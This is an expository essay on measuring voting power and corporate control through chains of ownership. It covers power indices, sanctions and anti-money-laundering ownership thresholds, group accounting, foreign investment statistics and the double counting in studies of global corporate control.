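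The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices may measure different things. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi follow Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover in separating a voter's power to influence a result from the share of the spoils the voter can expect from bargaining, and they treat Shapley-Shubik as a measure of the second. Banzhaf is in principle the better match for tracing influence, but its assumption that people vote as if by coin toss is a serious weakness.

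### Multiplying power through the layers

Suppose nine people sit in three committees of three. Each committee decides by majority and then casts one vote in a council of three, which also decides by majority. How often does one member's vote decide what the council does?

A member's vote decides her committee's position when the other two members disagree, which happens half the time if they vote by coin toss. Her committee then decides the result when the other two committees disagree, which also happens half the time. Her chance of deciding the council's vote is therefore 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4.

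If the nine voted directly, she would decide the result only when the other eight split four against four, which happens in 70 of their 256 possible combinations of votes. Her chance would be about 27%, slightly higher than the 25% she has when they vote through committees. A third layer, in which three such councils each had one vote in a larger body, would halve that 25% to 12.5%.

This is a product rule, but it multiplies chances of being decisive instead of shares. It requires that nobody votes in more than one body, that members vote independently, and that each person and each body is as likely to vote yes as no.

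The last condition fails if a committee needs more than a simple majority. If each committee had to be unanimous to approve a proposal, it would do so only one time in eight. The other two committees would then disagree about 22% of the time instead of 50%, so multiplying the ordinary indices would overstate everyone's power.

Separate membership is also a demanding condition. Miller (2008) discusses a proposal by Edelman to elect some members of an assembly from districts and others from the whole electorate. Edelman argues that this increases each citizen's power, but his calculation assumes that a citizen casts separate and independent votes in the two contests. An investor who owns shares in a subsidiary both directly and through its parent is unlikely to vote independently in the two companies.

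The product result doesn't hold for the Shapley-Shubik index. Banzhaf is the only non-trivial index for which multiplying the values at each level gives the value for the whole structure. Edwards and Weichenrieder (2009) cite this theorem in *Control Rights, Pyramids, and the Measurement of Ownership Concentration*, from a 1995 book by the game theorist Guillermo Owen.

Shapley-Shubik indices can't always be multiplied across levels. Suppose a council has three equal votes, two held by individuals and the third by a committee of three. Multiplying the indices gives each committee member 1/3 × 1/3, or 11.1%. But lining up all five people in random order and counting how often each is pivotal gives each committee member 13.3%. The Banzhaf chances can be multiplied, here 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, as long as this is done before rescaling.

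### Real votes are not coin tosses

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi's main objection is that people don't vote independently and at random. If they did, large elections would nearly always be extremely close.

Suppose the half million members of the nurse's pension fund could vote on how the fund uses its shares. If each member decided by coin toss, her chance of deciding the result would be about 1 in 890. But the same assumption implies that the yes vote would fall between 49.86% and 50.14% about 95% of the time. If the result instead varied around 50% with a standard deviation of five percentage points, her chance would be about 1 in 63,000.

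If everyone votes at random, as if by coin toss, a voter's chance of being decisive is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters, so doubling the electorate cuts that chance by about 30%. Gelman and colleagues checked this against American and European elections and found that the chance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, so doubling the electorate cuts it by about half. The standard calculation, which assumes random voting, therefore overstates the power of people in large electorates, and the error grows with the size of the electorate.

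Shared opinions can matter even more when one body sits inside another. Suppose each of the nine committee members has a 90% chance of voting the popular way on a question. A member now decides her committee's position 18% of the time, and her committee decides the council's vote about 5% of the time. Her overall chance of deciding the council's vote is therefore about 1%, down from 25%. The committees now give her more power than a direct vote of all nine members, in which her chance would be about 0.5%.

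Multiplying the chances at each level can also give the wrong answer. Suppose everyone agrees on half of the questions and votes by coin toss on the other half. Overall, a member decides her committee's position a quarter of the time, and her committee decides the council's vote a quarter of the time. The product is 1/16, but her true chance of deciding the council's vote is 1/8, because the close votes happen at both levels on the same questions. The correct calculation multiplies the committee's chance of deciding the council's vote by the member's chance of deciding her committee's position when the committee's vote matters. Shareholder registers don't contain the information needed to work out that second chance.

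Data on delegated voting show an error in the other direction. Members of Germany's Pirate Party used software called LiquidFeedback, which let them vote on proposals or give their votes to someone else. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015) compares the standard indices with the party's records. The indices understated the potential power of members who had collected many votes, but those members used less of it than they could have because they tended to agree with the majority. A fund manager who holds votes for thousands of savers might also have more power than their voting record shows.

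Defenders of the indices can reply that they were never forecasts. *Voting in the European Union* states that the Banzhaf index concerns potential voting power, not actual power. Measuring potential power is reasonable for someone writing a constitution, who may not want to build today's alliances into it. The indices also have some experimental support. In *Standard Voting Power Indices Work*, people bargained over blocks of votes in supervised online chat rooms designed to leave vote trading as the main political force. Two standard indices reflected the participants' power, while the plain share of votes did not. But shareholders at a real meeting have opinions about the company, and the experiment deliberately excluded influences like that.

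### Power indices for ownership networks

The voters at a shareholders' meeting are often organizations that make decisions by their own internal votes. To apply a power index to a chain of ownership, one replaces each company that holds shares with whoever decides how it votes. Gambarelli and Owen pioneered models of this kind of indirect control in 1994, and Crama and Leruth (2007) proposed an algorithm for networks in which companies own each other in loops. In *The power of corporate control in the global ownership network*, Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki (2020) extended the Shapley-Shubik index to a network of tens of millions of companies and shareholders. They call the result the Network Power Index.

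One of the paper's examples, with names added, has three final holders (Beth, Carl and Eva) and three companies (Alder, Dale and Fern). Beth owns 40% of Alder, and Carl and Dale own 30% each. Carl and Eva each own half of Dale. Alder owns 60% of Fern, and Beth owns 40%.

The index gives Carl and Eva equal chances of getting their way at Dale. If Carl does, he commands 60% of Alder and controls it. If Eva does, Beth, Carl and Eva command 40%, 30% and 30% of Alder, and each has a one-third chance of controlling it. Carl's overall chance of controlling Alder is therefore 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3), or 2/3, and Beth and Eva have 1/6 each. Whoever controls Alder also controls Fern.

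| Final holder | Share of Fern's income | Chance of controlling Fern |
|---|---|---|
| Beth | 64% | 1/6 |
| Carl | 27% | 2/3 |
| Eva | 9% | 1/6 |

Beth receives almost two-thirds of Fern's profits, but Carl is four times as likely to control it.

In a large network nobody can work through every possibility by hand, so Mizuno and colleagues use a simulation:

1. Every person and company starts with a label bearing its own name.
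2. For each company, the program adds together the stakes of all shareholders with the same label.
3. It draws these combined holders in random order, adding up their votes until the total passes 50%.
4. The holder who takes the total past 50% is the pivot, and the company takes the pivot's label.
5. The program repeats the process many times, so that labels travel down the chains, and discards the early rounds.
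6. A holder's index for a company is the fraction of the remaining rounds in which the company has that holder's label.

In a loop of companies that own each other, a label could circulate forever. To prevent this, the program occasionally gives a company its original label back. After 10,000 rounds on the small example, the simulated chances for Alder were 66.8% for Carl and 16.6% each for Beth and Eva, very close to the exact answers.

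The fourth step relies on a strong assumption. A pivotal voter completes a majority, but the program treats her as if she alone controlled the company and could cast all its votes elsewhere. In practice, she might have to accommodate her allies. Two owners who each hold half of Dale might also block each other, leaving neither in control.

In their results for 2016, Mizuno and colleagues weighted each company by its revenue. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, came first when they counted only direct holdings. It fell to 31,340th when they traced control further up, because the index attributes BlackRock's power to its own shareholders. The government of China then came first and the government of Norway second. Vanguard's index funds came sixth, although savers own those funds, so the tracing stopped one step before reaching people.

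Mizuno and colleagues stress that the index measures potential control and can't show whether BlackRock's shareholders ever tell it how to vote, so it would be a mistake to conclude that BlackRock has almost no influence. In *Power and Control in Complex Networks*, Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026) criticize the index for overlooking asset managers and other intermediaries that shape how power moves through a network. In *The flow of corporate control in the global ownership network*, Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki (2023) introduced a later measure that credits intermediate shareholders as well as final owners.

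Even for a single company, the choice of index can completely change how much voting power each shareholder appears to have. The Siemens family and Commerzbank both held indirect stakes in the German company Linotype-Hell. When Edwards and Weichenrieder multiply the Shapley-Shubik indices along each chain, the family gets 4.9% and the bank gets 5.6%. With the Banzhaf index, the family gets 100% and the bank gets nothing.

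### A test on German companies

Edwards and Weichenrieder then tested rival measures of control against share prices. Their sample was 207 listed non-financial German companies from 1991 to 1993, which gave 621 observations. They measured the largest owner's control in six ways.

Two of the measures use shares of the votes, either the immediate owner's share or the smallest share in the chain to the ultimate owner. The other four use the Shapley-Shubik index, either for immediate owners or multiplied up the chain, with a winning threshold of 50% or 75%. The 75% threshold is included because German companies usually need that majority for decisions such as mergers.

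| Average control of the largest owner | Immediate owners | Traced to ultimate owners |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 57.6% | 51.4% (weakest link) |
| Shapley-Shubik, 50% threshold | 78.3% | 69.1% |
| Shapley-Shubik, 75% threshold | 62.4% | 51.9% |

Edwards and Weichenrieder then tested how well each measure explained the ratio of a company's market value to its book value, which is the shareholders' stake as recorded in its accounts. They expected companies to be worth more when the largest owner received a bigger share of the income, and so had less reason to divert profits. Control could raise or lower a company's value, because a powerful owner can keep managers in check but can also exploit the other shareholders. To avoid comparing companies that differed in other ways, they relied on changes within each company over the three years.

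On four of the six measures, value fell as the largest owner's control increased and rose as that owner's share of the income increased, although the evidence was weak for one of the four. The weakest-link measure showed no effect of either. Results for the traced Shapley-Shubik measure with the 75% threshold were hard to interpret.

They then separated companies in pyramids from the rest. The measure produced the usual pattern in companies outside pyramids, where the weakest link is just the owner's direct share of the votes, but the pattern disappeared in pyramids, where the rule has to combine stakes. This is more damaging than the overall result, because researchers need the rule only for pyramids.

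Tracing chains to the top also brought no clear benefit, since measures that stopped at the immediate owner explained share values at least as well. Edwards and Weichenrieder acknowledge that none of their traced measures may have been good enough. They also point out that companies build pyramids for reasons other than separating control from income, such as moving capital within a group.

The test is informative but limited. The sample has too few pyramids, because Edwards and Weichenrieder left out companies whose chains ended at an unlisted firm with no ownership data. Ownership also changed little over three years, so the estimates rely on fairly small changes. One German sample doesn't settle the question either, because Claessens and colleagues had found the expected pattern in East Asia using the weakest-link rule.

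Share prices also offer an indirect way to study influence, because they reflect how investors expect an owner to affect the company's value. If a measure of control is unrelated to prices while several rival measures are related to them, that is a good reason to distrust it. But a measure that predicts prices well might only match the rough figures investors use themselves. An owner could also change what a company does without changing its value, for example by insisting that it keep a call centre in one town instead of another. And because control can raise value in some companies and lower it in others, finding no average effect doesn't show that owners lack influence.

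Tracing does better in a different kind of test. Polovnikov, Pospelov and Skougarevskiy (2021), in *α-Indirect Control in Onion-like Networks*, compiled a list of 1,007 British subsidiaries whose parents had named them in filings to the American securities regulator. They then tested how often various algorithms found the right parent from ownership data. Their own algorithm multiplies the stakes along every path and gives less weight to longer paths. It identified more than 96% of the controlling entities and beat the earlier methods, mainly because it was better at finding parents many steps away. The filings show which company is legally the parent, but not how often the subsidiary does what the parent wants.

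## Which rule sanctions law, company accounts and statistics use

Suppose P owns 50% of company A, and A owns 50% of company B. The product rule gives P 25% of B, and the weakest-link rule gives P 50%. The threshold rule gives P all of B or none of it, depending on whether exactly 50% meets the threshold. Sanctions authorities, accountants and government statisticians reach different answers for chains like this one. Below, P is a person or a company as each rule requires, and every share carries one vote and an equal claim on profit.

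### The 50 Percent Rule

When the US Treasury blocks a person under its sanctions, Americans must freeze any of that person's property they hold and may not deal in it. To stop blocked persons from getting around this by trading through companies, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) applies the 50 Percent Rule. A company counts as blocked if blocked persons own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company is not on a sanctions list.

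If P is blocked, A counts as blocked because P owns half of it, and B counts as blocked because A owns half of B. The test applies to each link separately, so P's multiplied share of 25% doesn't affect the result. If B were at the end of ten such links, it would still count as blocked, even though P's share of its profit would be about 0.1%.

Conversely, a blocked person who owns 49% of one company, which owns all of another, is entitled to 49% of the second company's profit. That is almost twice P's share of B, but her stake does not make either company count as blocked.

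OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, adds up the stakes of different blocked persons. In its example, a company counts as blocked because two blocked persons each own 25% of it, even if they are under different sanctions programmes. Before August 2014, a single blocked person had to own at least half of the company for this rule to apply, as JD Supra reported when the policy changed.

Blocked persons' stakes are also added together along chains. If A owned only 40% of B, and a second blocked person owned 10% directly, B would still count as blocked, because all of A's 40% counts once A is blocked. Multiplying stakes along the chain would give A's blocked owner and the second person only 30% of B between them.

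None of this shows that a blocked person controls the company. Two holders with 25% each might be rivals who always vote against each other. P can stop A from passing a resolution but can't pass one alone, and A is in the same position at B. The rule denies blocked persons the use of companies in which they have a large stake, whether or not they control those companies.

### The Affiliates Rule

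The US Commerce Department has adopted a similar test for exports. Its Bureau of Industry and Security keeps an Entity List of foreign parties, and exporters need a licence to send them certain goods and technology. Historically, a parent's restrictions did not apply to a separate, unlisted subsidiary, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains. The bureau was concerned that listed companies could avoid the restrictions by doing business through unlisted affiliates, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026).

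The Affiliates Rule, published in the Federal Register as *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), took effect on 29 September 2025. It extends the restrictions to any foreign company that is at least 50% owned by listed parties or by companies the rule already covers. If P is on the Entity List, the rule covers A and therefore B. Stakes are added together, so two listed parties holding 30% and 20% are enough. The company then faces the licence requirements of whichever listed owner has the strictest ones, even if that owner holds the smaller stake, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*. An exporter who knows that a listed party owns part of a customer, but not how much, must find out or apply for a licence.

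The rule was in force for six weeks. In November 2025 the United States suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce, in exchange for China suspending its restrictions on rare earth exports. On 9 November 2026, the day before the rule was due to return, the bureau extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) stresses that the rule is unchanged and will return when the suspension ends unless the bureau acts again.

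In late 2026, the two departments therefore treat the same chain differently, for reasons unrelated to how much influence P has over B. If P is both blocked by the Treasury and on the Entity List, the Treasury's sanctions reach B automatically, but the Entity List restrictions do not.

### Staying just below the line

People can keep their holdings just below any fixed threshold. Suppose P owns 5,000 of A's 10,000 shares and sells one to somebody who isn't blocked. P's stake falls to 49.99%, so by the arithmetic neither A nor B counts as blocked any more, although P's share of B's profit has only fallen from 25% to 24.995%.

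The Treasury responds by examining whether the sale was real. On 31 March 2026 it issued guidance on sham transactions, which Mondaq summarizes as making the 50 Percent Rule the minimum for companies' checks. The OFAC advisory lists factors for judging whether a blocked person has actually given up a stake or only appears to have.

This helps with a sale to a cousin who takes instructions from P. But it brings back the question of control, which the 50% test was supposed to avoid. The law firm Davis Polk sees a tension between the new guidance and the old rule, and cites enforcement actions between 2022 and 2025 over an American trust. The Treasury treated the trust as blocked because a blocked person could direct it, even though that person did not own half of it.

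A bank can use ownership records to apply a 50% test to thousands of customers, but it has to investigate to find out who directs a trust. The ownership test is easier to evade, while a broad test of control can leave honest businesses unsure whom they may deal with. It seems reasonable to use the ownership test for routine screening and the control test for suspicious cases, as long as nobody treats passing the ownership test as proof that a blocked person has no influence.

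### Finding the people behind a European company

Rules against money laundering, by contrast, require banks and certain other businesses to identify a customer's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Articles 51 to 54 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) set out how to find them. The regulation will apply from 10 July 2027, and two years later for two categories of business.

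Under article 52, a person is a beneficial owner if she has 25% or more of the shares, votes or other ownership interest in a company. The regulation calculates indirect stakes by multiplying the holdings along each chain and adding the results of separate chains. P has exactly 25% of B and so qualifies. JD Supra's *Changes in Beneficial Ownership rules under the new EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation* gives the example of somebody with 15% through each of two chains, who has 30% in total and also qualifies.

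Multiplying the stakes alone would miss the founder whose chain has stakes of 60%, 55% and 51%, because her share of the bottom company is only 16.8%. Article 53 covers her through a separate test of control. Owning 50% plus one share counts as control, and control passes down a chain if it exists at every level. P fails this test because P owns one share too few in A.

Article 51 also requires companies to look for control by other means, whatever their ownership figures. Such control includes the right to appoint or remove most of the board, relevant veto rights attached to shares, and power over how the company distributes its profit. It can also include informal agreements, family relationships and the use of nominees, who hold shares or board seats on someone else's instructions. P would not escape this test by transferring a few shares to a nominee.

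Some chains contain a controlling stake at one level and a smaller one at another. If P owns 51% of A, and A owns 30% of B, multiplying the stakes gives only 15.3%. Article 54 still makes P a beneficial owner of B, because P controls a company that has a large enough stake in B. P is also a beneficial owner of B if P owns 30% of A and A owns 60% of B.

Because of these provisions, multiplication matters in fewer cases than article 52 suggests. In a single chain without any majority stake, two links of exactly 50% are the only way to reach 25%. If there is a majority stake, the control tests may identify the owner anyway. Multiplication matters mostly when several small stakes lead to the same company, none of which would count alone.

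The regulation also replaces some confusion. In October 2022 a law firm wrote to the European Banking Authority that the market was applying three different tests under the existing directive, which sets the threshold at more than 25%. P's position depends on which one a bank uses:

- Multiplying the stakes gives exactly 25%, so P is not a beneficial owner of B.
- Checking whether each link exceeds 25% makes P a beneficial owner, because both stakes are 50%.
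- Requiring control of a company that owns more than 25% of B excludes P again, because P has only half of A.

The law firm used a chain of 100%, 100%, 50% and 50% to show how easily an owner could avoid disclosure under the first test. It exaggerated in calling the owner's real control of such a chain obvious, because an equal partner at either of the last two levels could block a decision. But it was right that avoiding disclosure should not be so easy. The authority's page still lists the question as under review. According to Deloitte's *Geldwäsche Compliance*, multiplying is not permitted in Germany, where the usual approach requires a majority or comparable control at each level.

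The new wording, "25% or more", covers an owner who holds exactly 25% but not one who holds slightly less. If P had 49.9% of A, the product would be 24.95%, and P would not qualify without some other form of control. The Commission can lower the threshold for high-risk kinds of company, normally to 15% at most, and must report by July 2030 on whether to lower it in general. A lower threshold would force P to give up more of the income to stay hidden, but P could still stay below it.

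### Group accounts

Company accounts use a control test and multiplication together. Under IFRS 10, the international accounting standard for groups, a parent company's consolidated accounts must include every company it controls and present the group as if it were one business. A company is controlled when the parent has power over its main activities, is exposed to returns that vary with its performance, and can use that power to affect those returns.

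Under IFRS 10, a majority of the votes is usually enough for control, but the standard sets no fixed percentage. In one of its examples, an investor with 48% has control because thousands of small holders own the rest and have no arrangement to vote together. The same 48% would usually not give control if one other person held the remaining 52%.

Suppose P is a company and B has sales of £1 billion and a profit of £100 million. A 50% stake alone, with one equal partner, would not normally give P control of A. But if agreements with the other owners let P direct A, and let A direct B, P's consolidated accounts will include all of B's sales and profit. The accounts then allocate £25 million of the profit to P's shareholders, £25 million to the other owners of A and £50 million to the other owners of B. Accountants call the other owners' stakes non-controlling interests and show them separately.

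P generally uses the equity method if it has significant influence over A without controlling it, or if it controls A jointly with a partner. P's accounts then leave out B's sales and include B's profit only as part of P's share of A's profit. That share includes £25 million from B.

The amount that belongs to P's shareholders is therefore the same in both cases, but the control test changes how much of B's business appears in P's accounts. Leaving out most of a controlled company's sales and debts would hide much of what P's managers direct, but including all of its profit without dividing it among the owners would make P's shareholders look richer than they are.

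### Counting foreign investment

Statisticians face a similar problem in measuring foreign direct investment, in which an investor in one country acquires a lasting stake in a business in another country and gains some influence over how it is run. The international standard comes from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Its *Main concepts and definitions of foreign direct investment* sets the threshold for a direct investment relationship at 10% of the votes and gives three ways of applying it to chains of ownership.

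The participation multiplication method is the product rule with a 10% threshold. If P and B are in different countries, P's 25% makes B one of its direct investments.

Under the direct influence/indirect control method, the first stake must be at least 10% and every later one must be more than 50%. P's stake in A passes, but A's stake in B is one share short of a majority, so B does not count.

These two methods are fallbacks for countries that have practical difficulty with the OECD's preferred method, the framework for direct investment relationships. The framework classifies a company as a subsidiary if the investor has more than half the votes, and as an associate if the investor has between 10% and 50%. Influence passes through a majority stake undiminished, but each smaller stake reduces it by one degree. A subsidiary's associate and an associate's subsidiary therefore both count as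 associates of the investor, but an associate's associate is excluded. B is excluded for this reason, because both links in P's chain are exactly 50%.

| Stakes in the chain | Product | Multiplication | Direct influence/indirect control | Preferred framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 25% | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| 50%, 51% | 25.5% | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| 80%, 12% | 9.6% | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |
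| 51%, 51%, 51%, 51% | 6.8% | Does not count | Counts | Counts |

Multiplying stakes is an unreliable way to find companies an investor can influence. It leaves out the company at the end of four majority stakes and includes B, where P may have to persuade an equal partner at both levels. The preferred framework handles both cases better, but it is still crude because it treats a 12% stake the same as a 50% stake.

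The OECD acknowledges that some investors with 10% of the votes have no significant influence and that some with less have an effective voice in management. It still tells statisticians to apply the 10% threshold strictly, without considering board seats or exchanges of managers, so that figures from different countries are comparable. When they measure the income from these investments, however, they credit the investor with its proportional share of the earnings.

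### Choosing a rule for influence

Each of these institutions has chosen a rule to prevent a particular mistake. The Treasury wants to stop evasion, and would rather freeze a company that is three-quarters owned by other people than let a blocked person trade through it. European regulators want to find hidden owners. Naming one person too many is a relatively minor problem for them, so they can count anyone who meets any of several tests. Accountants have to avoid misstating profit, so the shares they assign must add up to the total profit.

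A measure of human influence has no similar reason to lean in one direction. Under the 50 Percent Rule, it would credit both P and an equal partner in A with all of B. Under the product rule, it would credit P with 25% of B no matter who owned the other half of A.

Of these tests, the one in IFRS 10 comes closest to measuring influence because it takes the other shareholders into account. But it is hard to apply to millions of companies because it needs people who know each company and can judge who directs it. A practical measure could use shareholdings to find the likely holders of influence, then check the important cases for agreements, vetoes and appointment rights. The measure should report shares of income separately, as group accounts do.

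European law also deals sensibly with companies for which no beneficial owner can be found. Under article 63, such a company must explain why and give the details of its senior managers instead. But according to the regulation's preamble, these managers "are not the beneficial owners". A measure of influence should make the same distinction and leave part of a company's conduct unattributed when the evidence doesn't lead to a person, even if the company has named somebody on the form.

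## Double counting and how to remove it

Suppose a subsidiary runs call centres and sells £100 million of services a year. Its parent owns all of it and has no other business. A pension fund, which belongs to its members, holds 40% of the parent. The founder holds 25%, and the other 35% belongs to people whose names are not in any database.

Someone attributing these sales to organizations and people could list £100 million for the subsidiary, £100 million for the parent, £40 million each for the fund and its members, £25 million for the founder and £35 million for the unnamed shareholders. Each entry is defensible, but they total £340 million, while the business sells only £100 million.

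The excess comes from counting the same sales at every layer. If the parent puts another holding company between itself and the subsidiary, the total rises to £440 million, although nobody has gained anything. Anyone comparing two countries by such totals could conclude that one has more powerful owners when it only has longer chains of ownership.

Funds that invest in other funds also cause double counting. If one fund has £100 million of shares, and a second has £50 million of shares and £50 million invested in the first, the two funds report a total of £200 million, but the shares are worth only £150 million.

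### Rules whose shares do not add up

Some rules produce too large a total even within a single layer. Suppose two funds each own half of a company, and each fund has two equal owners, so four people ultimately own the whole company.

| Rule | Each person | All four |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 25% | 100% |
| Weakest link | 50% | 200% |
| Threshold, if exactly half is enough | 100% | 400% |
| Threshold, if it takes more than half | 0% | 0% |

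Only the product rule divides the company among its owners.

A total above 100% can be correct. If the company can act only when all four agree, each of them can block it alone, so what it does depends fully on each. If three votes are enough and all four want the same thing, no one person's vote can change the outcome, although together they decide it. Influence in this sense isn't divided among people, so the individual figures can add up to 400% in the first case and 0% in the second.

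Treating these figures as shares leads to errors, such as the claim that people hold 70% of the influence over a company and machines hold 30%. Dividing every score by the total makes the scores add up to 100%, but then one person's score falls when somebody else's rises, even if her position hasn't changed.

### An organization and its members

A fund with 40% of the votes in a company may get credit for those votes while its members get credit for them too. Suppose there are 100 decisions about how to vote the fund's shares. The members decide 10 through their stated wishes, the trustees decide 30, and the asset manager's staff decide 60. Crediting the fund with all 100 and the members with their 10 gives a total of 110. The fund's 100 should be a subtotal, with the members, trustees and staff listed under it.

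Abeltino and colleagues separate ultimate controllers, at the end of the ownership chains, from intermediaries that transmit or mediate control. Both are worth measuring, and a table can have a column for each, but adding the two columns together would count the same control twice.

Influence can also be double counted within a group. If half a million members could swing the fund's vote only by acting together, giving each of them credit for the whole swing would count it half a million times.

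### When companies own each other

Suppose companies A and B each hold £100 million of real assets, such as buildings and machines, and each owns 20% of the other. Each company is worth its own £100 million plus a fifth of the other's value, so each is worth £125 million.

The extra £25 million builds up in steps. A's stake in B's assets adds £20 million, B's stake in A gives A a £4 million claim on its own assets, the next round adds £0.8 million, and so on. Together, the two companies are worth £250 million on paper, but their real assets total £200 million.

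Counting only what outside investors hold removes the double counting. They own 80% of each company, and 80% of £125 million is £100 million, so the two groups of outside investors hold £200 million in total.

For a larger group, let C be a table in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the fraction of company *j* that company *i* owns. Let *a* be the list of real assets each company holds directly, and V the list of company values. Then:

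V = a + CV, which gives V = (I − C)⁻¹a

Here I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The inverse adds up direct holdings, holdings of holdings, and so on without end. Multiplying each company's value by the fraction of it that outsiders own removes the inflation.

Brioschi, Buzzacchi and Colombo developed this accounting in 1989. Elliott, Golub and Jackson use it in *Financial Networks and Contagion* (2012, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014) to study how one organization's failure brings down others. They assume that a company fails when its value to outsiders drops too low, because value that two companies create only on paper by owning each other does not help either stay in business. *Financial contagion in investment funds* (2016) applies the same correction to funds that hold units of other funds.

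The method also shows whose money is at risk. In the example, A's outside investors have a claim on 83.3% of A's assets and 16.7% of B's. If A's buildings lose £60 million of their value, A's outside investors lose £50 million and B's lose £10 million. Every pound of assets belongs to exactly one outside investor, as long as a chain of ownership leads from every company to some outside investor.

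Cross-holdings are therefore a solved problem when measuring income, but they are much harder to handle when measuring control, as the best-known study of global ownership found.

### The network of global corporate control

In *The network of global corporate control*, Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011) measured how concentrated control is among the owners of the world's transnational corporations. Using a 2007 database, they looked for companies that held at least 10% of the shares of companies in more than one country. To avoid counting one business group many times, they replaced a company with its ultimate owner if that owner was listed on a stock market. This gave them 43,060 transnational corporations. They then traced ownership stakes upwards and downwards from these corporations, which produced a network of 600,508 companies and shareholders with just over a million stakes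 between them.

They measured each holder's control by the revenue of the companies under it:

cᵢ = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼvⱼ + Σⱼ Cᵢⱼcⱼ

In this formula, *vⱼ* is the revenue of company *j* and *Cᵢⱼ* is the degree of direct control that holder *i* has over it. The first sum is the revenue that *i* controls directly. The second adds the control that those companies have over others.

The main results assign direct control by the threshold rule, set at 50%. Vitali and colleagues repeated the analysis with control equal to the percentage of shares, and again with control proportional to the square of each stake, which favours a holder who is much larger than the rest. Under the squared rule, if the stakes are 30%, 10% and 10%, the largest holder gets 82% of the control.

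They found that 737 holders, or 0.61% of those ranked, had 80% of the total control. Revenue was less concentrated, with the top 4.35% accounting for 80% of it. The network also had a core of 1,318 companies, each of which owned part of every other, directly or through a chain. Companies in the core held roughly three-quarters of the ownership of core companies. Within the core, 147 transnational corporations held nearly 40% of all the control, and about three-quarters of them were financial companies. Barclays, a British bank, ranked first with 4.05% of the control, followed by Capital Group, an American asset manager.

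The choice of control rule made little difference. Reaching 80% took between 648 and 763 holders under the three versions, and the core group's share was between 37% and 40%.

### How loops inflate control

The study's appendix shows how the formula overstates control when companies own each other. It uses six companies, each worth 1, four of which form a dense loop. Each company's score is its own value plus the value of everything it controls. The uncorrected scores are 6, 50, 27, 49, 55 and 1, so one company scores 55 even though all six are worth only 6 in total.

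Control passes around the loop and back to the company it came from, so that company is counted as controlling itself. Vitali and colleagues remove this double counting by deleting every link that leads into a company before calculating its score. This lowers the scores of the four companies in the loop to between 4.4 and 5.

The first company holds a small stake in the loop and has no owners in the network. Even after the correction, its score is 6, the value of the entire network. Vitali and colleagues consider this obviously wrong as an estimate of control, so they add a step that gives a holder outside the loop only the control its direct stake justifies. This lowers the company's score to 1.5.

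The figure of 6 was right for income, though. The first company is the loop's only outside owner, so all the profit the loop pays out must eventually reach it, however small its stake. The calculation traces dividends to outsiders correctly but gives an absurd answer for control. Vitali and colleagues were right to treat income and control differently, although their replacement is a reasonable convention rather than a measurement of who would win a vote.

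### What the 80% is a percentage of

After both corrections, the six scores still add up to about 21, although the real value is only 6. The same happens with A and B. The correction lowers each company's score from £125 million to £120 million because it stops counting the company's control of itself through the other. The total is then £240 million, which is closer to the £200 million of real assets but still too high, because each company's assets count once in its own score and again, in part, in the other's.

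The corrections remove double counting caused by loops, but not by layers. To see how this affects a ranking, suppose Priya owns all of a holding company that owns all of a manufacturer with £100 million of revenue, while Quentin directly owns all of a retailer with the same revenue. The formula gives £100 million of control each to Priya, her holding company and Quentin. Priya and her holding company together have 67% of the total control, but the manufacturer makes only half of the total revenue.

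Vitali and colleagues built their cumulative figures by ranking holders and adding up their scores, so holders on the same chain can both contribute to the total. The 80% attributed to 737 holders is therefore a share of all the control scores added together, not of the revenue of transnational corporations. The same is true of the nearly 40% held by the core group. That figure probably overstates the group's reach, because companies with many stakes in each other are counted repeatedly, but the published totals don't show by how much.

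Headlines omitted this distinction. The Mancunion's *How 147 companies control 40% of the global economy* (2019) also replaced the revenue of transnational corporations with the whole economy.

Two of the same researchers had earlier avoided double counting in *Backbone of complex networks of corporations* (Glattfelder and Battiston, 2009), a study of 24,877 listed companies in 48 countries. They ranked the shareholders, took the top one and listed the companies in which it held more than 50%. Then they added the next shareholder, along with any company in which the two together held more than 50%, and continued down the ranking. At each step they added up the market value of the companies on the list, so each company counted once, however many of the chosen shareholders owned shares in it.

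This produces a true percentage of the market, but it assumes that shareholders act together. If the top two hold 30% and 25% of a company, the method treats the company as under their joint control even if they always vote against each other. The result is best understood as the share of the market the largest holders could control if they all cooperated.

### Whether the holders have the control

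Several critics thought the 2011 study went wrong before any adding up began. Faust (2014), in *Global Corporate Control*, points out that many of the shares credited to banks belong to the banks' clients. For example, Deutsche Bank owned asset managers that looked after €944 billion in 2012. The bank did not own that money, and the law kept it separate even if the bank went bankrupt. The bank earned fees for managing the money rather than the profits on it.

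Faust also questions the ranking's assumption that a bank tells its asset managers how to vote. A fund manager might want to limit bonuses at large banks while its parent bank wants to keep them. His research on German and Anglo-American asset managers suggested that funds belonging to the same bank or insurer did not act as a unit.

The case of Barclays supports him. Much of its score came from an asset management business that it sold to BlackRock in 2009, and Faust expected BlackRock to top any later ranking for that reason. If selling one subsidiary can remove Barclays from the top of a ranking of the world's most powerful shareholders, the power probably lay more with the subsidiary or its clients than with the bank.

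Other entries look like simple double counting. Faust writes that State Street, ranked fifth, mainly held shares in safekeeping for other investors' funds, and wonders whether those shares were subtracted from the funds' own totals. Two companies from the Capital Group appear in the top 50. The Depository Trust Company is ranked 39th, although it holds shares on behalf of banks and brokers and has no business strategy to impose on other companies.

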